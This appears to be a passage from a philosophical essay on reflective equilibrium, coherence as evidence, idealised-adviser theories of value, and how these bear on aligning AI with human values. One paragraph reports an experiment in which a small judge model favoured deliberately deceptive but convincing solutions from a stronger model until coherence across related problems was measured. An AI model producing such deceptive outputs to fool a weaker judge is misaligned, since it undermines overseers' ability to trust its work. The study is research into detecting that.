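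Scanlon accepts that this is largely correct. He insists only that the method rules out identifying any class of judgements in advance as already justified, or leaving any class out from the start. He also says that "apparent alternatives" to the method are illusory, because people can bring any rival way of justifying moral beliefs into it. McPherson answers that these claims conflict. If the method rules anything out, it has real alternatives, such as giving a class of judgements authority whatever the person thinks of them.

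McPherson seems to have the stronger argument, though the method is still useful. It requires us to consider every view, much as a court must hear every witness, but it doesn't determine which views we should believe.

McPherson also worries about how much the method relies on what people are disposed to accept, since people who think hard can still reject good arguments and accept bad ones. Some people continue to endorse the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds at roulette makes black more likely, after thinking about it. As a teenager, McPherson himself lost a little money betting against a friend who had clearly explained the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. Switching to the remaining door doubles the contestant's chance of winning.

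McPherson then describes a woman called Hapless, who thinks that suffering doesn't matter if it happens on a future Tuesday, an attitude Derek Parfit invented. Being told that the distinction is arbitrary does not move her. She could make her moral views more coherent and better informed by her own lights, and keep her opinion about Tuesdays. Or she could switch, for no reason that makes sense to her, to the view that suffering matters on every day of the week. McPherson admits that the first change is rational in a way the second is not. Yet the second is the one that makes her views better. Hapless would endorse the first change but would find the second alarming.

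A person can therefore endorse a change that doesn't improve her moral views, or fail to endorse one that does. Few of us would want Hapless to change her mind at random, since most random changes are for the worse. But when she tells us that she is satisfied with her views after reflection, we learn only that she endorses them, not whether they have improved.

### When agreement is evidence

People still feel, with some justification, that it counts in a principle's favour when it fits both many separate judgements and a theory of human nature. Norman Daniels tried to set out the conditions for such support. His independence constraint requires that the background theories behind a principle rest partly on something other than the judgements the principle already fits.

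The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the constraint with a man who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. He accepts the principle that justice requires everyone to have enough, and he claims that two further theories support it: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these imply that nobody should be badly off. But if he denies responsibility only because of his original conviction, the second theory restates that conviction and adds no support for the principle. It would add some support if he had come to deny responsibility by studying causation and the brain.

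Daniels wants this extra support because a principle can fit a set of judgements by accident. Every coin in someone's pocket may be silver, but not because of a law of nature, and we can tell partly because the generalisation is unconnected to the rest of what we know about coins. DePaul replies that considering enough cases would also expose accidental fits, and that someone who invents background theories to suit her moral judgements isn't following the method. Margaret Holmgren suggests that using both cases and background theories may be best, which seems sensible.

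Independence is valuable because people who judge separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and two people who don't communicate each have a 30 per cent chance of getting it right. When wrong, each is equally likely to choose any of the nine other answers. Both are right 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and they agree on a wrong answer about 5.4 per cent of the time (9 × (0.7/9)²). So if we learn only that they agree, the chance that they are right rises from 30 per cent to about 62 per cent (9 ÷ 14.4), even though neither is reliable alone.

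Small changes to the example make most of this effect disappear:

| The two judgements | Chance that they are right, if they agree |
|---|---|
| Independent, each right 30% of the time | 62% |
| Independent, each right 10% of the time (pure chance) | 10% |
| Independent, each right 5% of the time | 2% |
| Each right 30% of the time, but one copies the other | 30% |
| Each right 30% of the time, but one copies the other half the time | 34% |
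| Independent, each right 30% of the time, but each makes the same tempting mistake 40% of the time | 34% |

The row for pure chance illustrates Brandt's objection with numbers. Agreement makes judgements more credible only if they already have some credibility. If they are less reliable than chance, as the judgements of people with a shared prejudice may be, agreement is evidence against them.

In reflective equilibrium, the two judgements might be a person's verdict on a case and the verdict that follows from an offered principle. As Rawls pointed out in 1951, her verdict doesn't independently test the principle if she derived it from that principle. Most people who know a principle probably derive some of their verdicts from it, and the table suggests that even occasional copying significantly weakens agreement as evidence for the principle.

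Many moral questions also have only two possible answers, such as permissible and wrong. If two independent judgements are each right 60 per cent of the time, their agreement raises the chance that they are right only to about 69 per cent, because two wrong judgements would also agree. A detailed principle that agrees with a detailed judgement, say about exactly how much someone owes and to whom, is better evidence than a shared yes or no.

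For ethics we can't fill in the first number, because we would need a list of the correct answers to find out whether someone's moral judgements are right 30 per cent of the time. Victor could read the same table and conclude that random killing is very likely to be required, because so many of his judgements agree.

### Why more coherence need not mean more truth

Greater coherence may not make a set of judgements more likely to be true, even when the judgements are independent and better than chance. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved, roughly, that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of claims from independent, partly reliable sources is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

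For example, suppose two sets each contain three claims, and each set initially has a 10 per cent chance that all three are true. In the first set, there is a 30 per cent chance that exactly one claim is false and a 60 per cent chance that all three are false. In the second, there is a 10 per cent chance that exactly one is false and an 80 per cent chance that exactly two are false. Three independent witnesses then assert the three claims in each set.

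If each witness is ten times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false, the first set now has a 77 per cent chance of being entirely true and the second 85 per cent. If each witness is only twice as likely to assert a true claim, the figures are 31 and 29 per cent. Which set is more likely to be entirely true therefore depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A measure of coherence depends only on how the claims bear on one another, which is the same in both cases, so it can't rank the sets correctly in both.

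Coherence can still matter a lot in particular cases, as the ten-answer example shows. But a person can't tell which of two moral outlooks is more likely to be true just by comparing how coherent they are, or how they score in a formal model of equilibrium. She also has to know how far to trust the judgements that went into them.

Language models are one case where coherence improves accuracy and where we can say where the improvement comes from. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) measure the coherence of a set of answers by the logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the whole set. That probability is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Their procedure repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again in light of its current answers to the others. Nobody supplies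 any correct answers.

They tried this on a small model with sets of 100 mathematical word problems. Over 40 rounds, its average accuracy rose from about 25 to 36 per cent, and from roughly 30 to 40 per cent on separate test questions. In another experiment, a still smaller model judged solutions by GPT-5, some of them deliberately wrong but convincing. The judge preferred the deceptive solutions when it rated solutions by how probable they looked, but the honest ones scored higher when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems supported each other. Apparently, a convincing error fits badly with correct solutions to related problems. Qiu and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and note that deception that arises naturally might not show the same pattern.

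They trace the accuracy to the model's original training on a vast amount of text. That training makes its answers better than chance from the start, so agreement among those answers is some evidence that they are correct. They prove that the best starting point, by one measure of worst-case accuracy, is the model whose probabilities are closest to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Someone who starts far from the truth can therefore take no reassurance from the theorem.

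Even with a good starting point, the most coherent set of answers need not be the most accurate in every sense. In one of their examples, people have a 30 per cent chance of putting mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and otherwise choose separately among other sauces for each. "Mayonnaise on both" is the most probable pair of answers. But 35 per cent of people choose mustard for burgers and 35 per cent choose ketchup for chips, so answering "mustard" for burgers and "ketchup" for chips would get more individual answers right on average, even though that pair is less coherent.

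Pursuing coherence too far also did harm. In early trials, the model sometimes collapsed when it relied only on its latest answers. The researchers think this happened because it moved towards a narrow range of highly coherent but poor answers. They fixed this by giving half the weight to its original context. Elgin's preference for starting commitments has a similar purpose.

Qiu and colleagues ask whether their procedure could settle on something coherent but false, like a conspiracy theory. They argue that the original training makes this unlikely, but leave open whether it is enough to determine a single best equilibrium. They add that false ideologies have almost always been exposed because they didn't cohere with new observations. Their example is the moral defence of slavery, which clashed with the idea of universal human rights.

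The example is weaker than they suggest. The idea of universal rights is also a moral view, and a defender of slavery could remove the clash by denying that everyone has such rights, as many did. The clash counted against slavery only because the idea of rights deserved more trust. Qiu and colleagues also point out that one can replace the original model with another, such as one trained to be safe or to predict what people find easy to read, and the procedure will then favour answers that suit that model. A model trained only on slave owners' writings would presumably move towards a very coherent defence of slavery.

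### What endorsement is supposed to do

How much this matters depends on what we want endorsement for. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and some realists, such as David Brink, treat reflective equilibrium as a way to get evidence about those truths. Kelly and McGrath's argument applies fully to this use. If random killing is wrong independently of what Victor thinks, his endorsement doesn't make his view more likely to be true unless his moral judgements have some initial credibility.

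Realists can reply that most people's judgements do have some. They may be right, but the method can't establish it. Rawls avoided the question by describing reflective equilibrium as "a kind of psychology", which presupposes no objective moral truths. If the aim is only to describe a person's moral outlook, Victor's equilibrium describes his well. McPherson thinks this postpones the difficulty, since most moral philosophers want to know what is right, not just what they are like. They also can't reduce their goal to whatever the method achieves. He says it would be absurd for an astrologer to answer a criticism based on astrophysics by replying that only astrology can show whether astrology succeeds.

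Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept or are committed to. In the simplest version, a moral view is right for a person because she would endorse it in equilibrium. Fit and improvement are then the same thing, so endorsement in a completed equilibrium always shows improvement. But in this version Victor's equilibrium makes it right for him to kill at random. Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts similar consequences for perfectly coherent eccentrics, but stresses how unlike any human being they would be. Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid such consequences by arguing that anyone who values anything at all is committed to valuing humanity, in others as well as in themselves. Many philosophers doubt that her argument works, but if it does, Victor has overlooked something that his own values imply, and his equilibrium isn't complete.

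Path dependence is a second problem for constructivists. McPherson thinks it probably leaves no single set of principles that a person would accept in wide equilibrium. This gives a realist a reason to be less confident, but for a constructivist it means that the person has several moral truths, or none, until she takes a particular route. In Freivogel's simulations, every sentence and its negation each belonged to some full equilibrium. If actual people were like that, then on the simple version of constructivism nothing would be right until someone had chosen the order in which to consider cases. Some theories therefore appeal to what a better informed version of the person would approve.

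Endorsement can also have a political purpose. People who live under shared rules disagree about morality, and it seems wrong to impose rules they could never accept. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the main task is to find fair principles for AI systems that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles. In his later work, Rawls hoped for similar agreement on political principles. A Catholic, a utilitarian and a follower of Kant might all support freedom of worship, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook.

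Victor's case is a much weaker objection here, because his endorsement of random killing gives him no authority over his victims, who don't endorse it. The conditions for good evidence also matter less. Suppose all the citizens of a town support a rule because they read the same honest pamphlet. Their agreement is weak evidence that the rule is right, because they didn't reach their views independently, but it may still be fair to apply the rule to them. In the moral graph trial, 89 per cent of participants thought their value had ended up in a fair position, which is stronger evidence of legitimacy than of wisdom.

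The objection applies again when Victor refuses to endorse the law against murder. Nobody thinks his refusal makes the law illegitimate. Rawls deals with such people by asking only what reasonable citizens could accept, so he needs an account of who is reasonable, and that account can't consist of what people endorse. People may also endorse an arrangement that treats them badly because they have never seen a better one. And a rule that everybody could accept may still be mistaken. Conversely, for most of history, a rule protecting animals' interests would have failed this test almost everywhere, but Singer would say it was right.

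When people accept a moral view offered to them, their acceptance can make it legitimate to act on that view without showing that it is true. Anyone who designs institutions or AI systems can be tempted to confuse legitimacy with truth, because they can measure agreement.

### Choosing methods by their record

Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a method that doesn't rely on a person's own approval at all. Matthew Adelstein describes it in the essay he wrote as Bentham's Bulldog and calls it arguably the most promising plan for getting AI systems to do philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might trust intuitions more than another, prefer simpler theories, or give verdicts on cases more weight than general principles. The developers would see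 which constitutions did best on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then trust those constitutions on questions whose answers nobody can check.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman says people tend to think less about how AI could extend advanced knowledge and advice to subjects they now leave to subjective judgement, including philosophy, history, foreign affairs and much of social science.

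The proposal would do what McPherson says reflective equilibrium can't, because the constitutions differ on the questions of method that philosophers dispute, and we could use the test to choose between them without asking anyone which moral conclusions they like. It also suggests a way to set the weights in formal models of equilibrium. Ruth, for example, could balance simplicity against her starting judgements in whatever way works best on questions with known answers.

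But the right weight to give simplicity may be different in ethics. Physicists have done well by preferring simple theories, presumably because the laws of physics are fairly simple. A system that learned from this to prefer simplicity strongly would tend to favour moral theories with a single principle, such as utilitarianism. Philosophers who think there are many basic duties would say the system had wrongly assumed that ethics is as simple as physics. Adelstein mentions this kind of worry himself.

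His other, more serious worry is that getting the right moral answers may depend on having the right starting intuitions, which good reasoning can't supply. Suppose two systems make the same predictions about everything, prove the same theorems and get the same scores on every test, but disagree about whether animal suffering matters. The test can't separate them, because no checkable question depends on what they disagree about. Victor could likewise be very good at forecasting, including forecasting how upset everybody would be.

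Adelstein replies that superintelligent systems would probably lack some of the biases that distort human intuitions. People often neglect the size of a problem, for example, because they can't picture large numbers. This reply is good but limited. Someone who would pay no more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000 is making a mistake that also shows up in checkable tasks, and a system that doesn't make it should give better moral advice. The same applies to wishful thinking, errors of logic and false beliefs about what a policy will do. Many moral disputes depend on such errors, so a well-tested adviser could improve people's views considerably. It could help Ruth learn what her money will achieve, but if she has the facts right and has reasoned well, it wouldn't help her decide whether distance matters in itself.

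He also suggests combining the views of the systems with the best constitutions, in the hope that their quirks will cancel out. That works only if their errors are independent, and systems that learned from the same human writing may share its moral mistakes.

Developers could test part of the proposal fairly easily. They could rank constitutions by their success in mathematics and physics, then see whether the ranking holds for history questions whose answers they had kept out of the training data. If the constitutions that did best in physics did no better than the others in history, there would be little reason to trust them in ethics. If they did much better, that would be encouraging, though history is still a subject with facts to find. Developers might also train systems only on texts written before 1700 and see which constitutions lead the systems to condemn slavery. This would measure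 moral insight against our own considered judgement that slavery is wrong. We may be confident enough in that judgement to use it this way, as long as nobody describes the result as independent confirmation.

The proposal looks better if constructivists are right that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Adelstein points out that an AI system could then find these truths more easily, because we can check what people would care about in other circumstances. Researchers could have a system predict which views people will hold after a year of study and discussion, then check the predictions a year later. But whether constructivists are right is itself a philosophical question, and this kind of experiment would not answer it.

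## Idealised advisers as the standard of improvement

A year of study might change Ruth's mind about what she owes to strangers, and another ten years might change it again. Some philosophers extend this idea to a hypothetical person who knows everything relevant and makes no mistakes in reasoning. They judge a view by whether this person, called an idealised adviser, would approve of it. The adviser is often an improved version of whoever needs the advice.

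Appealing to an idealised adviser may explain how someone can accept a bad view on reflection. If Ruth endorses a principle because she has overlooked something, her adviser, who overlooks nothing, would reject it. Victor is a harder case, because he was sure that he must occasionally kill at random and reasoned flawlessly from there. If more knowledge would change his mind, his adviser is a better standard than his own equilibrium, but otherwise the adviser will agree with him.

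### Five ideal judges

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer is not an improved version of any actual person. He knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them at once, as vividly as if he were looking at them. He has no interests or emotions directed at particular people as such, so he is never jealous or in love. He is consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because an observer who already knew what was right couldn't help explain what rightness is.

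Firth's ideal observer would see a refugee's hunger as clearly as Ruth's pleasure in her new coat, and he wouldn't care that the coat was hers. But Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two ideal observers might react differently, since normal human beings differ. If one approved of Ruth's gift and the other disapproved, the gift would be neither right nor wrong by Firth's definition.

Brandt's own account, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), starts from a person's actual desires. He asks which of them would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without the influence of rewards, evaluative language or anyone's prestige. The facts are those that the science and public evidence of her time support. A man who has feared all dogs since one bit him might lose the fear by dwelling on how few dogs bite, in which case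 the fear was irrational. If no amount of reflection of this kind would remove it, Brandt counts it as rational. He then defines wrongness by asking which moral code fully informed people would support for a society they expected to live in.

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) defines what is good for a person, whether or not it is morally good. He imagines an actual person, A, with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances, and perfect skill in choosing means to his ends, and calls this idealised version A+. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were himself in A's situation. Roughly, a person's good is "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing".

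David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as human beings can. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he had no craving doesn't value cigarettes. Sobel points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis's ideal judge needs perfectly accurate powers of imagination but not every true belief. Lewis admits that people can hardly ever be sure they have imagined something fully enough, and says they should do their best and hold the result tentatively.

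The adviser in Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) must also reason well about her desires. On Smith's account, a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if her fully rational self would want her to do it in them. That self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes adding and dropping desires to make the set more coherent and unified, an idea Smith takes from reflective equilibrium. He thinks all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things for the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, he says, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

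These accounts answer different questions. On Railton's account of what is good for Ruth, her improved self may say that she should buy the coat. Railton uses a different standard for moral rightness, roughly what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally.

The accounts also differ in how much of the actual person they keep. Firth's observer has none of Ruth's attachments, whereas Brandt and Railton keep every desire that would survive full information. Keeping those desires gives Ruth more reason to care about the verdict, but it also allows bad initial desires to shape it. Railton accepts this for non-moral good. He grants that some people may by nature need unappealing things to flourish, and he would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they are good for those people. So killing might be good for Victor in Railton's sense and still be wrong.

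### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who is homesick and miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. He is also dehydrated, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his improved self, knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he wants milk.

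We have to ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie because what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself may be very different. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no wish to learn anything because he already knows everything, but Lonnie might benefit from learning a great deal. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) explains that Railton words the question this way to avoid the conditional fallacy. The fallacy is to test a claim about something by imagining a change that alters the thing itself.

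Smith later illustrated the point with an example from Gary Watson. A squash player has suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would calmly walk over and shake hands. But in his actual state he might lash out if he went near, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court.

Railton thinks clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of ordinary facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to have them. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Railton compares this to a perfectly informed person who gives a one in five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. The physics explains her judgement, not the other way round. The comparison is imperfect because the chance of that rate of decay is one in five whatever anyone wants,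 whereas dehydration is a reason for Lonnie to avoid milk only because he would, if informed, want to get over it.

Suppose Lonnie receives a note at his hotel with advice to drink clear fluids and avoid milk. Lonnie-Plus doesn't exist, so the note must come from a doctor, a guidebook or a chatbot, and its advice can only be an estimate of what Lonnie-Plus would say. If the note includes no reasons, Lonnie is in the same position as Eleanor when her friend told her that eating meat was wrong. If the reason given is that he is dehydrated, he can look for signs such as dark urine, though Railton remarks that people often can't detect dehydration by introspection. He can also ask a pharmacist about milk.

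Lonnie can also try the advice and see how he feels, though in Railton's story nobody advises him. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then notices a sign for 7-Up, a drink he knows from home, and buys several bottles. The next morning he feels much better. After more trips and more upset stomachs, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels ill and to dislike the thought of milk.

This kind of checking takes several attempts, because Lonnie might have recovered anyway. Suppose he will be well by morning nine times in ten if clear fluids help, and half the time if they don't. If he starts out undecided, one good morning should make him 64 per cent confident that they help (0.9 ÷ 1.4), and three in a row should make him about 85 per cent confident.

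Lonnie doesn't need to understand any of this. Railton says people who learn from experience may not know where their new desires came from, and that these desires may still be wrong. So Lonnie can improve without endorsing anything. He could also hear an excellent explanation of dehydration, endorse it and still crave milk.

Railton predicts that people will know their own interests best, and agree with each other most, where trial and error works well. He also warns that someone can live her whole life without recognising some of her most fundamental interests. If Ruth's improved self tells her to give away the price of the coat, she can find out whether the money reached anyone and whether she misses the coat. But she can't test afterwards whether she had a duty to give, as Lonnie can test his drink by seeing whether his stomach settles. Feeling pleased with herself wouldn't show that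 she had the duty, since Victor might feel pleased too.

Railton thinks whole societies do get some feedback about morality. When a society gives a group's interests too little weight, the group becomes discontented and may cause unrest, which puts pressure on the society to change its rules. This pressure may explain some of the progress that workers and oppressed minorities have made. The feedback works badly for anyone who can't organise or protest, such as the animals that Singer wrote about or the refugees in Bengal whom Ruth could help.

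### Whether one person could know enough

To compare two lives, A+ has to know what each would be like from the inside. Sobel argued in 1994, and Connie Rosati in 1995, that no single person could know this about every life open to someone. One of Sobel's examples is a first kiss. Lonnie might have kissed any of many people first, and to compare those experiences properly, Lonnie-Plus would have to know what each would have been like as a first kiss, but he can have only one first kiss.

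An idealised adviser might learn about the lives he has not lived from reports, but reports can leave out what matters most about an experience. Or he might live through each life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Suddenly remembering thousands of lives would probably leave him too bewildered for anyone to trust his preferences. L. A. Paul's problem about becoming a vampire is similar, but here the difficulty affects the adviser as well as the person who needs advice.

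Rosati was more concerned with character, because what a life is like depends on who is living it. A patient, solitary woman and a restless, sociable one would experience the same years in a convent differently. To know both experiences, an adviser would need both temperaments, and nobody can be patient and restless in the same way at the same time. An adviser with neither temperament might understand the facts about both women, but it would be unclear why either should care what that adviser preferred.

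Railton anticipated part of this worry. We often know how someone's wants would change after a small change in belief. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief can consist of many small ones, so perhaps we can extend such predictions all the way to A+. Railton notes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't matter in the end, and he calls that a big "if". The order mattered when Ruth heard three arguments about runaway trolleys, because each order could leave her with a different view. Perhaps order wouldn't affect an adviser who had every argument in mind at once, but he'd still have to weigh them.

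He also suggests that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so a complete set of beliefs might determine a complete set of desires. That may be true of his examples, careers and ways of life. But people who agree about the facts of abortion or meat-eating often disagree about what to do. If beliefs fixed desires, one would expect their disagreement to shrink faster than it does.

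Railton allows that the adviser, A+, might find several sets of wants equally appealing, so that a person has several equally good options. That seems acceptable for careers but less so for morality, because if Ruth's adviser is indifferent between saving the refugee and buying the coat, Ruth does nothing wrong by buying it.

These objections count more against defining a person's good by an ideal adviser's wishes than against taking advice. If "good for Ruth" means whatever a perfectly informed Ruth would want for her, and there could be no such person, it is unclear what the phrase means. But Ruth can still learn from imperfect advisers. A friend who has lived in both a city and a village can help her decide whether to leave the city, even without having lived everywhere else. An adviser judging a principle about famine relief should know what hunger is like and what aid achieves, which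 is much easier than fully knowing every possible life.

### The same facts in different words

David Velleman raised a different problem in *Brandt's Definition of 'Good'* (1988). Brandt wants people to represent the facts vividly, but a person can represent the same facts in words, pictures, numbers or metaphors, and each may affect her desires differently. Until we know which representation to use, we don't know what she would want if she were fully informed.

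Someone who is fully informed about two options might still prefer either, depending on how the information is presented. In an experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people, most participants chose the safer of two programmes when its description mentioned lives saved, but few did when it mentioned deaths. Both descriptions were true, and each could be worked out from the other.

Brandt could require her to consider every description, but she would still have to consider them in some order and decide how much weight to give each. Lewis could reply that imagining something fully differs from hearing it described, because it brings a person as close as possible to the thing itself. This works for the taste of a pineapple but not for the disease, because nobody can experience a one-third chance that 600 people will live, and many moral choices depend on chances and large numbers.

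A more modest reply would be to trust the adviser only where every fair description leads to the same preference. Lonnie-Plus would want clear fluids whether he considered the problem using a diagram of the gut, a table of recovery times or a memory of being ill. Where the preference changes with the description, we would say that full information does not settle the question, and the adviser would give no answer. We would still have to decide which descriptions are fair.

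### Why the judge should be ideal at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked what entitles philosophers to consult an improved person instead of the actual one. He was challenging theories on which our attitudes make things good. Sobel explains the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. If I want to know the time, it makes sense to check that my watch's battery is charged, because there is a correct time and a well-maintained watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever my watch showed, a watch with a dying battery could never be wrong, so I would have no reason to charge it.

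Similarly, it makes sense to inform Ruth before asking her opinion if there is a right answer she might miss. But if her attitudes make the answer right, Enoch sees no good reason to change them first. Philosophers could say they idealise because actual desires give absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. Enoch replies that this is an ad hoc change to make the theory give the answers we already wanted. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly revise the ordinary notion of value. Sobel notes that many defenders of idealising theories, including Brandt, Lewis and Railton, have presented them as revisions of this kind.

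Sobel answers that finding out a person's attitude to something requires information. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would have. Sobel gives authority to the desires a person would have with an accurate idea of what each option would be like, because those are more truly desires for the options themselves.

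Sobel compares idealisation to a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers would clean her palate between tastes, make sure she was equally hungry for each and vary the order so that traces of toothpaste didn't always spoil the same flavour. They could do this without knowing which flavour she would choose, and without thinking that there was a correct favourite apart from what she liked. So an idealised procedure can have a purpose even if it doesn't track an independent standard. Sobel adds that people who wanted to rig a theory to get particular answers would be unlikely to choose an adviser whose opinions are so difficult to discover.

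Enoch also thought that a person's good must be connected to her as she is now, or it will seem alien to her. But Sobel points out that visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat, and don't feel that a restaurant they would like after trying it is alien to them. In a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch returns to the fact that these philosophers privilege some of our responses over others. Dale Dorsey takes a position between the two, arguing that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not ones idealised in the way most subjectivists suppose.

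Sobel's answer is convincing about ice cream and quite convincing about marriages, but he defends it only for well-being, and it is much weaker for moral views. Suppose Victor learned exactly what his killings would be like for his victims and their families. Most people who fully imagined this probably could not go on thinking that the killings were required, but a skilful torturer often has a very accurate idea of what his victim feels. An accurate forecast corrects mistakes about what an act would be like, and Victor may not be making such a mistake.

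We could exclude Victor's adviser by requiring ideal judges to care about other people, as Firth nearly did when he required his observer to be normal. Their verdicts might then be much better. But as Enoch points out, we would have added the requirement because we already think that caring about people is better than not caring. The judges would then be applying a moral standard that we had to find some other way.

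### Advice a person could come to care about

Rosati's *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) connects the adviser to the actual person more closely. On her view, which she calls two-tier internalism, something can be good for a person only if it meets two conditions:

- There are conditions under which the person would care about it for her actual self, while thinking of herself as about to take up her actual self's position.
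- When she is in an ordinary good state for thinking about such things, she would care about what she would want under those conditions.

She is in an ordinary good state when she is awake, calm and thinking clearly, isn't drugged or hypnotised, and isn't overlooking information she could easily get. These conditions are only necessary, so meeting them doesn't prove that something is good for her.

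Clear fluids can meet both conditions for Lonnie. He would want them for himself if he knew about his dehydration. If the actual Lonnie learned, in a calm moment, that he would want them once he understood his illness, he would take that seriously even while he craved milk. But if someone told him that a month of hypnosis would make him want to count the tiles in the hotel bathroom for the rest of his life, that would give him no reason to start counting.

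Rosati's proposal partly answers Enoch, because the person's own concerns explain why one way of improving the judge has authority and another doesn't. It also allows a kind of acceptance between endorsement and deference. Ruth may be unable to see why a principle is right but still see that someone who had lived through a famine and read the best objections would be better placed to judge it. She can then endorse the conditions of judgement before she knows the verdict, which gives her a reason to rely on that person's opinion.

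The difficulty is that a person's present concerns may lead her to reject conditions that would in fact improve her. In 1970 C. P. Ellis might have dismissed anything he would think after becoming Ann Atwater's friend, on the ground that friendship with a black activist would corrupt his judgement. A defender could reply that Ellis did care about the facts, and that he came to see he had been wrong about who was using whom. But if he had lacked any concern that spoke in favour of the meetings, Rosati's second condition would have taken his side. It ensures that advice is not alien to a person, and some good moral advice is alien at first. (Rosati was writing about what is good for a person and not about what she owes to others, so this counts only against extending her proposal to morality.)

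### Extrapolating human values for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, applied a similar idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

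In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His extrapolated wish is for box B, and he would agree as soon as he saw inside. Yudkowsky describes the distance between a person and her extrapolated wish by how hard it would be to explain the wish to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, the wish would seem obvious to her, but only after long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. People can use their own reflection to check wishes at a short distance and perhaps at a medium one, but at a long distance they have to rely on the system.

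Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, list idealised preferences as one of several possible targets for AI, along with people's actual preferences, the results of a fair vote and whatever the true moral theory requires. They warn against assuming that human preferences are the right target, since some people are sadists and humanity has a poor moral record. They suggest that a personal assistant that can affect only its user may reasonably follow that user's preferences, but that a system able to shape humanity's future should not depend on one person's whims.

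Dale and Saad also consider what happens if a person discovers that her values came from an unreliable source. If you learned that you believed baobab trees were native to Australia only because someone had given you a pill that causes this belief, you should stop relying on that belief. Some philosophers argue that evolution has affected our values in much the same way. A fully informed adviser would know the origin of every one of Ruth's values and could discard those with an unreliable source, but he would need other values to decide what to put in their place. On the most ambitious version of the argument, all of her values are suspect, and more information would leave him with nothing to correct them by. Dale and Saad stress that such arguments are extremely controversial. A less ambitious one might remove only a few biases, and the adviser could use the rest of Ruth's values to decide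 what should replace them.

Even without doubts about evolution, there is more than one way to improve a person. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines this problem for "idealizing subjectivism", his name for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. One improved Ruth might have spent a century reading philosophy alone, and another might have spent it working in refugee camps. Both know all the relevant facts, but the first thinks that Ruth may keep her coat and the second thinks she may not. If Ruth chooses between them by her present values, she is using those values to set the standard that was supposed to correct them. If she asks a third improved self to choose, she must first decide how to improve that one.

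If every reasonable way of improving Ruth led to the same view, she wouldn't have to choose. Carlsmith concludes that, without such strong factual assumptions, idealised values can't provide the authoritative standard some people want from them. He still accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they value, and that they can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical selves. But he thinks a person can't keep trying forever to approximate the self she "would become", and at some point has to take part in deciding who to be. This describes Ruth's position well if no moral truth exists apart from her attitudes. If one does exist, she can still hope that one of the two improved selves has got closer to it, though neither can prove that to the other.

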